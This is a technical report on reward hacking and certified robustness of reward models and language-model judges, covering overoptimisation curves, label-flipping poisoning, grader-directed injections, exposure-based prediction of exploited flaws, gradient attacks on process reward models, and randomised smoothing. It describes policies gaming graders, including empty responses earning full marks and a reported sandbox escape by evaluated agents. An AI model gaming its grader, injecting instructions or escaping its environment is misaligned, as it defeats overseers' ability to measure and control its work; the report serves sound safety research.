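# Certified robustness of reward models: what can be guaranteed when a policy optimises against a learned grader

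## How reward models are used, who attacks them, and what a certificate states

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system. Developers use these scores to train language models towards answers that people prefer. The best-known method for doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers once a model is in service. The score only approximates what the developers want, so a system that optimises it can produce outputs that score well without being good.

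Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning concerned with proving limits on how much a model's decisions can change when its input, parameters or training data change. Most early work was on image classifiers. Reward models add a difficulty because the policy they help train is often what finds their errors.

### Training a reward model and optimising against it

Training starts from pairs. Developers take a prompt $x$, sample two responses from a language model, and ask an annotator (a person or another AI model) which is better. Each judgement becomes a triple: the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. The reward model $r_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, is usually a pretrained language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating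 Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the annotator prefers $y_w$. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the choices that annotators made. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, and a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

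The language model in training is the policy, $\pi_\phi$. In each round of reinforcement learning it samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most set-ups also charge the policy for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

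Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that difference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against thinking of this as supervised training with a different loss. The policy learns from its own samples, so the data shift whenever the policy does.

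Many current methods compare responses within a group. The policy writes $K$ responses to one prompt, the reward model gives them the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group average:

$$A_j = s_j - \bar{s}, \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_K}{K}.$$

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the last response should have an advantage of −0.5 and become less likely. If the reward model mistakenly gives that response 0.9, the average rises to 0.725 and the response's advantage becomes +0.175, so training reinforces the worst response in the group. It also reinforces the second response less, because that response's advantage falls from 0.3 to 0.075.

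Best-of-N optimises against the same scores without changing the policy's weights, by sampling N responses and returning the one with the highest score. The policy could have written any of these responses without best-of-N, but a larger N makes rare ones more likely to appear. A flawed response that occurs with probability 1 in 1,000 per sample has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. The system will return it if the reward model overrates it enough to give it the highest score.

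Process reward models and language-model judges are closely related to reward models of this kind. A process reward model scores a chain of reasoning step by step, whereas an outcome reward is one number given after the final token, as described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026). A language-model judge is a language model that grades according to written instructions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function of the samples under evaluation and a context of criteria and examples. It can score one sample, choose between two or rank several. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict becomes a reward. The judge reads the question, the response and one criterion from a rubric, then outputs true or false, and the response earns that criterion's weight if the output is true.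 This report calls all of these graders.

### Reward hacking and the gold-reward experiment

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises the grader's score while the true reward, the quality the designers want, stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter test, defining overoptimisation as the regime in which more proxy reward (the usual term for the imperfect score) strictly lowers true reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

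Some grading errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a grader that overrates every response by the same amount. It still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-N picks the same response as it would with correct scores. Errors that rank bad responses above good ones do cause harm, and they are hard to rule out because no training set comes close to covering the possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token responses. Pan and colleagues point out that as the policy changes, it moves further from the grader's training data, and the grader has to extrapolate.

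Researchers cannot observe the true reward, and asking people to judge every output during optimisation costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised policies against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N, and tracked the gold score throughout.

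The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the distance from the initial policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the price of drift above). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$; at twice that distance the optimised policy is no better than the one it started from. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with N up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results for N up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so a gentler decline.

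Later experiments have used the same design with different kinds of grader. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies proxies that write out a verdict, and uses a gold evaluator that does the same. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trains on rubric scores, the gold score on a medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

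In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that gold reward mostly levelled off under reinforcement learning rather than falling, even though 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy reward came with no gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had switched off in most of their runs. The two results are reasonably consistent, because when Gao and colleagues did use a penalty, it acted much like stopping the run early.

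The gold model is itself a learned grader, so its reliability also needs checking. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes training and evaluating with the same family of judges as a circular test. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* averages two gold models from different families and checks them against judges from an unrelated family, which agreed with the gold reward on 85% to 86% of pairs. This agreement is decent, but it leaves about one pair in seven in dispute. The gold-model design also doesn't capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledged at the outset.

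### Who attacks a grader

A pupil can attack a language-model grader by writing in the middle of an essay that the earlier grading instructions no longer apply and that the essay must receive full marks. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested this attack and found that it could override a simple, unprotected grading prompt. Scientists can also attack an AI referee that reviews their papers. *When AI reviews science* (2026) lists invisible text, stacked keywords and misleading conclusions among their options, while *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) concerns authors who game the referee by revising only the presentation. Outsiders like these start from a particular text and alter it, usually within limits, because the essay still has to pass for an essay. "All edits of at most *r* tokens" is a natural way to describe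 what they can do.

Someone with access to the preference data can attack before the reward model is trained, by swapping the labels "preferred" and "rejected" on some pairs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies an attacker who can only flip labels, and analyses the minimum cost of steering the reward model to the attacker's target. Labels can also be wrong because annotators make mistakes or lack expertise. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) treats these errors separately from deliberate flips. An attacker can choose the small subset of pairs whose reversal does the most damage, so a guarantee against 5% random errors does not carry over to 5% deliberate ones.

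A policy can exploit a grader's weakness without having access to the grader or intending to exploit it. Wahi stresses that an optimiser does not have to represent the weakness either, because preferentially keeping high-scoring outputs can concentrate probability on outputs that exploit it. Each reinforcement-learning run in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* drew 512 responses per step for 600 steps, or 307,200 in all, which gave it many chances to find overrated responses. Any overrated response with a positive advantage became a little more likely. One of the graders scored invented specifics higher than honest uncertainty, and the policies that Wang and colleagues trained against it made up details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of test questions.

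Gao and colleagues distinguish this blind drift into error from a policy that actively manipulates its grader. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, and cautioned that their curves may not hold once models can. The 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues already includes manipulation of the judge in its taxonomy of reward hacking.

The policy is also the hardest adversary to prove guarantees against, because it generates responses from scratch and there is no original text from which to count edits. A proof about small edits to one response covers only text close to that response, and the policy's next sample may have almost no phrases in common with it.

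### What a certificate states

A certificate has the form "for every change in this set, this property holds". To interpret one, a reader needs to know the object certified, the set of changes (the perturbation set), the guaranteed property, and the confidence of the proof.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a simple example for text. The object is the label that a classifier gives to one sentence, and the property is that this label stays the same. The perturbation set contains every sentence that differs from the original in at most *d* words, and the certified radius is the largest *d* for which the proof succeeds. The method uses randomised smoothing, which estimates probabilities by sampling random variations of the sentence, so the confidence is at least $1-\alpha$, for a small $\alpha$ fixed in advance. The guarantee applies only within these terms. For example, the perturbation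 set includes only sentences of the same length, compared word by word, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who adds a sentence.

The same form also applies to properties other than labels. Ono and colleagues certify the sign of a response's advantage against changes to the weights in the reward model's last layer. Because that layer is linear, an exact formula gives the radius without sampling error.

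The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) states the general rule that a verification method must not certify a decision if some allowed change would break it. This must hold either always or with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When a method does not certify a decision, a harmful change may exist, or the method may be too loose to rule one out. Settling every case is NP-complete, and methods that do so do not scale to networks of ordinary size, so practical certificates tend to be conservative.

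Attacks give an upper bound on a grader's worst-case robustness, while certificates give a lower bound. Take 100 correct decisions by a grader, and let its worst-case robustness be the number that no change in the perturbation set can overturn. An attack that overturns 10 shows that this number is at most 90, though a better attack might overturn some or all of the remaining 90. An attack that overturns none leaves the upper bound at 100, where it started. A certificate for 60 of the decisions shows that the number is at least 60, because no attack within the perturbation set, including any invented later, can overturn them.

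The gap between the two bounds can be wide. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared five networks on 10,000 test examples. One network, trained on adversarial examples, appeared to withstand a strong attack, but the best available certificate guaranteed far less robustness. Only the network trained for certifiability did well on both measures.

A certified decision can also be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence for every input, so it is certified everywhere but useless. The problem is worse for graders, because the policy may find a response precisely because the grader overrates it. If that response is well inside a certified region, the certificate guarantees that small edits will not undo the overrating.

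Other guarantees do not hold for every change. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds a safety judge's average error over prompts and responses from a deployed generator. This bound is useful for monitoring that generator, but a judge with a low average error can still badly overrate a few responses, and optimising a policy against the judge can make those responses common.

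In an older line of work in reinforcement learning, "reward certification" means guaranteeing how much reward an agent will collect. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that balance a pole on a cart or play the Atari game Freeway while an adversary distorts their observations or changes some of their actions. From 10,000 simulated episodes, the method computes a lower bound on the agent's average total reward that holds, with 99% confidence, for every distortion within a fixed budget. It certifies the agent's behaviour and takes the reward function as given. That is reasonable in a game, because the designers want the points that the game awards. If the reward came from a learned grader, the same proof would give a lower bound on the grader's score, including any part of that score that came from reward hacking.

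## The attack surface of a learned grader and how it is measured

The attack surface of a grader is the set of ways an optimiser can obtain reward that the true reward function would not give. It is easiest to define for a grader that outputs only "correct" or "incorrect", such as a language-model judge that compares a response with an answer key. It can be defined as a list of the grader's errors, or as the same list with each error weighted by how often the policy triggers it. Which flaw matters most can depend on the definition used.

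### The surface as a set and as a weighted quantity

Let $r^*(x,y)$ equal 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tilde r(x,y)$ be the grader's verdict on the same scale. As a set, the attack surface contains every wrong response that the grader accepts:

$$S = \{(x,y) : r^*(x,y) = 0 \ \text{and}\ \tilde r(x,y) = 1\}.$$

For a reward model with numerical scores, the counterpart is every response that outscores a better response to the same prompt.

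The set of flawed responses that a grader accepts depends only on the task and the grader, so a proof that the set is empty would hold against every policy. But nobody can check every possible response, and a certified radius around one rejected response covers only small edits to it. In practice, researchers choose a kind of flawed response, submit examples of it with many prompts, and record the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of these examples that the grader accepts.

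As a weighted quantity, the attack surface is the probability that a response from the policy $\pi$ is both wrong and accepted:

$$W(\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(x,y)\in S\big].$$

This number changes whenever the policy does. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measure it separately for each pattern of flawed response. If the policy draws $N$ responses per training step, and a share $\hat p_f$ of them show pattern $f$, then the pattern earns on average

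$$\text{exposure}_f = N \times \hat p_f \times \mathrm{FPR}_f$$

rewarded responses per step. The share $\hat p_f$ is the policy's propensity to produce the pattern.

Suppose a training step draws 256 responses. The policy produces one flawed pattern 2% of the time, and the grader accepts it 61% of the time, so its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 rewarded responses per step. The policy produces another pattern 1% of the time, and the grader accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 2.3. An audit of the grader alone would rank the second pattern as the worse flaw, even though the first is rewarded more often in training.

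A grader may also wrongly accept a large set of responses that the policy almost never produces. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 known flawed patterns in 174,760 responses from a small language model and found only 19 instances. Even a judge that accepted every instance would have rewarded fewer than one per 30 training steps. Another judge they tested accepted essentially only one of the 14 patterns, but did so on 84.7% of problems. It is dangerous if the policy often produces that pattern, but fairly safe otherwise.

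### Where errors enter the reward

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. Most graders in these studies compare a response with a reference, such as an answer key or a test suite. Errors enter at four points: the reference labels, the extraction of the answer, the checker itself, and any access the policy has to the checker or its environment.

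If a reference label is wrong, a grader that applies it perfectly will still reward a wrong answer. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi collect, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of graded reasoning steps. For a reward model trained on preferences, the equivalent error is a pair whose "preferred" and "rejected" labels are swapped.

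Before a grader can compare an answer with the reference, software has to find the answer in the response and put it in a standard form. The software's settings greatly affect which answers are accepted. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, which had been rewritten but were mathematically identical to the reference. Extraction also determines what a language-model judge reads. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the judges receive the last answer that the policy has put in a box or, if there is none, the last 1,000 characters of the response, so a response with no answer can reach the judge word for word.

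The checker may be a set of rules, a test suite or a model. Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while language-model judges tend to accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM erred the other way in one test, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its type. Some judges also accept responses with no content. Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time.

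A policy with access to its checker can raise its reward without writing a better response or a deceptive one. In work the survey covers, Wu and colleagues trained coding models that could overwrite the program evaluating them. One model ended up hacking the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents under evaluation broke out of their isolated environments in July 2026, many of them while reasoning about how to pass their grader, and that some gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

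Neither definition of the attack surface given above covers this last kind of error, because both assume a fixed verdict $\tilde r(x,y)$ for each response, and an agent that rewrites its grader changes $\tilde r$ itself. A proof about how a grader scores text does not cover an agent that can replace the grader, so protecting the grader from tampering requires separate security measures.

### Random and systematic errors

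Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or the presence of a particular word. A policy can learn to trigger only systematic errors, because no property of the response besides its correctness affects the probability of a random one.

For random errors, one number summarises the effect on training. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the grader rejects. A wrong response then earns an average reward of $\rho^+$, and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$. Both cases fit into one formula:

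$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

Every response receives the constant $\rho^+$, so it disappears when training subtracts the group average. The gap between correct and wrong responses shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

A grader that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones has $J = 0.7$. In theory, the policy still learns to answer correctly, at about 70% of the normal rate. At $J = 0$ the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and below 0 training favours wrong answers.

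Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions ($J = 0.2$), Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50% ($J = 0$), it did not learn. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips ($J = 0.4$), where the theory predicts only slower learning. False positives also reduce performance more than false negatives at the same $J$. In a coding experiment by Rad and colleagues, the final score was 20.8 with a clean grader. With $J = 0.3$, it was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives.

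Systematic errors can make $J$ entirely misleading, because it averages over the responses that the policy currently writes. For example, a grader might accept every correct response and only one kind of wrong response, which makes up 1% of the policy's wrong responses. Its false-positive rate is then 1% and its $J$ is 0.99. If training shifts the policy until all its wrong responses are of that kind, the false-positive rate rises to 100% and $J$ falls to 0, even though the grader has not changed.

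Gupta and Joshi take the distinction from Egashira and colleagues, who deliberately produced this kind of failure in simple arithmetic tasks. With a sound grader, the policy solved 85.6% of problems. When the grader also accepted any response containing a particular trigger word, accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was a stock opening phrase, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The loss of accuracy tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it conferred, a quantity close to exposure.

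Some systematic errors do little damage because the policy never learns to exploit them. Zhang and colleagues trained on programming problems whose tests passed some wrong programs. The training reward was too high, but accuracy on other problems did not suffer. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. A developer who knows only a grader's error rate can't tell this case from the one that ended at 0.6%.

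### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit. They used 14 patterns from earlier studies of judges' weaknesses, including strings of symbols, random characters, bare claims to be correct, text posing as an instruction to the grader, and opening phrases for a chain of reasoning with no reasoning after them. They submitted an example of each pattern to each of seven judges on 471 mathematics problems and recorded how often the judge accepted it.

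The policy's natural propensities were too low for exploitation to begin, so the researchers raised them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the flawed patterns. They trained three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This changed the propensities without changing the judges' false-positive rates, which let the researchers separate the effects of the two. They then sampled 4,000 responses from each version, for hard and for easy problems, to measure its actual propensities.

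Each run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares responses within a group. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a separate checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of outputs that were wrong, showed the pattern and passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations. Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two difficulty levels and three versions of the policy; nine tested three further judges on hard problems; and three were controls with no flawed examples in the fine-tuning data.

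The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five, it ranked first on neither. None of the three control runs showed any exploitation.

These 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, and flawed patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, an unnaturally large share. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more, each with its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners. They recorded their predictions before training, and exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs.

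| Score | First exploited pattern named, 12 main runs | First exploited pattern named, 6 two-pattern runs | Exploited patterns separated from the rest (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 | 0.847 |

The last column, which covers the 24 runs with the first four judges, gives the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one. By this measure, the false-positive rate predicts exploitation nearly as well as exposure does. An audit of the judge alone can therefore identify the dangerous flaws fairly reliably, but it is much worse at predicting which of them the policy will exploit first.

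Two of the two-pattern runs used patterns with the acceptance rates from the earlier example, 61% and 90%. The policy produced the 90% pattern less often than expected from its share of the fine-tuning data, so the gap in exposure was wider than in the example, at about 3.3 for the 61% pattern and 0.9 to 1.4 for the 90% pattern. The 61% pattern won both runs, at steps 50 and 60.

Exposure also gives a rough idea of when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, the patterns that took off had each collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses beforehand, so a pattern that collected them twice as fast got there in roughly half the time. Lyu and colleagues fitted

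$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03 \log(\text{exposure}),$$

where $t$ is the step at which exploitation begins. An exposure of 3.1 gives a prediction of about step 87. The predictions are loose: for one run the 90% window stretched from step 44 to step 153. All six two-pattern runs fell inside their windows but came earlier than the central estimate.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, told the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones with 97.9% accuracy, against 93.3% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one run. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the flawed patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Ordinary wrong answers dominate an accuracy test, so a judge can do well on it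 and still accept responses that contain no answer.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

All 12 cases of exploitation involved hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, rather than easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a flaw only on the hard problems. No pair showed the reverse. Some patterns did not spread on easy problems even at exposures of up to 9.4, whereas an exposure of 1.92 was enough in one run on hard problems.

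GRPO's scaling of rewards helps to explain this. After subtracting the group average, the method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight responses of which the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted response has the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If the judge accepts only one response and it is flawed, then $q = 1/8$ and that response's advantage is about 2.5. If the judge also accepts five genuine answers, then $q = 6/8$ and the flawed response's advantage is only about 0.5. Across the vulnerable judges, the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

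Rejected responses have a negative advantage, so a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all responses to easy problems. A pattern with a 61% acceptance rate gains nothing there. On hard problems, where the judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses, the same pattern does far better than average. Lyu and colleagues built this comparison into a second score,

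$$\hat p_f\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}_f - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}},$$

where $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. It raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by giving lower ranks to the patterns that had stayed flat on easy problems.

The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two datasets, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. However, the gap in advantage remained when the researchers looked at only one dataset. Wu and colleagues' work on overwritable evaluators also suggests that difficulty matters, since their models returned to hacking most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

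### Patches and later takeovers

A developer who discovers a flaw can add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues simulated such patches by repeating four of their runs with a rule that masked one pattern. In two runs they masked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy had been exploiting a different pattern and continued to do so. In the other two they masked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another, and the patch delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

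Exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in three of the four masked runs, while the false-positive rate identified it in none. In the fourth run, exposure identified a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's responses overall. That pattern had hardly any advantage, and it never spread.

A flaw with low exposure before training can still be exploited later. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern also took off, 10 to 130 steps after the first, and had replaced it by step 300. Its exposure before training was 0.89 to 1.46, lower than that of any pattern exploited in the main runs. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward rises to about the rate at which the judge accepts that pattern. Only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can then earn a positive advantage. One pattern later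 replaced another in six runs altogether, and each time the replacement had the higher false-positive rate.

For a new pattern to take over, the policy must also keep sampling it long enough for training to reinforce it. In one run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, so the policy kept using the first pattern. The weighted measure therefore predicts where exploitation starts, but where it can move next depends on which errors in the set $S$ the policy still samples. Flaws with high acceptance rates are thus worth fixing even when the policy rarely triggers them.

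The false-positive rate may also drift during training. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the judges' acceptance rates stayed close to those in the audit for at least the first 10 steps. However, Gupta and Joshi report that the false-positive rate of a grader that works without an answer key rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. Although they compared different models rather than following one policy through training, their result suggests that an audit on a weak model's mistakes can badly understate how often the grader accepts a strong model's mistakes.

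### Searching for unknown flaws

Exposure can be calculated only for patterns someone has thought to test. Lyu and colleagues worked with 14 known patterns and one small policy, and note that larger policies may find others. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for unknown flaws in process reward models, using three tiers of tests with increasing pressure. The researchers applied it to three models that grade mathematical reasoning, two from Skywork with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and one from Qwen with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate the chance of success at each step, so the researchers used the last step's score as the reward. The Qwen model is meant to find the first mistake, so they used the lowest step score.

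The first tier edits existing solutions and needs no access to the grader's internals. Edits that preserve the meaning should not change the score, and edits that break the reasoning should lower it sharply. Both 7-billion-parameter models met the first requirement, as rewording a solution or changing its length moved the average score by 0.04 or less. They met the second inconsistently. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's average score by 0.78 but Skywork's by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered Qwen's by only 0.07, so its scores were nearly the same on average with or without the problem.

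In the second tier, the attacker has the grader's weights and uses gradients to search for tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. Adding 100 tokens raised the smallest Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems not used in the search. The larger Skywork model's scores were much harder to raise, and their average never exceeded 0.39. The attack failed on the Qwen model, whose average score on the problems used in the search fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Each of these averages covers only eight solutions.

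The third tier trains a policy on the grader's scores and tracks the policy's real accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school pupils. They report near-perfect rewards, above 0.9, while accuracy stayed below 4%. These figures combine two runs. With the smallest Skywork model as the grader, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, and accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0%.

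The Qwen model had withstood the gradient attack, but ordinary training defeated it completely. The policy learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem, and then stop. That sentence contains no mistakes, so a grader that checks for mistakes gives it full marks. The gradient attack could not have found this response, because it only added tokens to solutions that already contained errors.

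For the Skywork run, the researchers measured how much of the reward came from style. On new problems, the trained policy's responses scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.246 for the original policy. When another model reworded the trained policy's responses without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. That drop of 0.169 is 43% of the total gain. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but the policy's accuracy during training was very low, so there is little reason to attribute that part of the gain to better reasoning.

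In the first tier, rewording lowered Skywork's average score by only 0.02. The comparison is imperfect because the two figures come from different sizes of the model. Still, the first-tier test used solutions that nobody had optimised against the grader, while the later test used responses that training had selected for their high scores.

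## Certificates over the text being graded

Tests that reword or edit responses can only sample the possible changes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 200 trillion ways to replace two tokens in a 200-token response. A certificate has to cover all of them without trying each one. The main technique for text is randomised smoothing, which replaces the grader's single output with the average of its outputs on many noisy copies of the input.

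### Turning a reward into something certifiable

Most certification methods are designed for classifiers, which output labels, but a reward model outputs a number. One solution is to certify comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_a$ and $y_b$, let $f = 1$ if $r_\theta(x,y_a) > r_\theta(x,y_b)$ and $f = 0$ otherwise. Ono and colleagues note that this turns reward modelling into binary classification of the gap between two scores. The smoothed grader prefers $y_a$ if $f = 1$ for more than half of the noisy copies of the input, and the certificate proves that no change in the perturbation set reverses this preference.

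The other solution is to certify the score itself. The score must be bounded, because otherwise one rare noisy copy with an enormous score could dominate the average. A developer can convert any reward to a scale from 0 to 1, for instance with the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry loss. The certificate then bounds how far the average score can move.

### Gaussian smoothing and its radius

The best-known form of smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, applies to inputs made of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. Let $f(z)$ be 1 if the grader reaches a particular decision on input $z$, and 0 if it does not. The smoothed grader uses the probability of that decision under Gaussian noise:

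$$g(x) = \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=1], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose this probability is $p$, and an attacker moves the input from $x$ to $x'$, a distance $r$ away. The certificate needs a lower bound on $g(x')$ that holds for every $f$ consistent with $p$.

The worst such $f$ outputs 1 mainly on noisy copies that are much more likely to come from $x$ than from $x'$. How likely a copy $z$ is under $x'$, relative to $x$, is

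$$\exp\left(\frac{\lVert z-x\rVert^2-\lVert z-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The squared terms in $z$ cancel, so this ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies along the direction from $x$ to $x'$. The worst $f$ is therefore 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, and 0 on the other.

In any single direction, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. For $f$ to equal 1 with probability $p$, the boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker's move brings the input closer to the boundary by $r$, which gives

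$$g(x') \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

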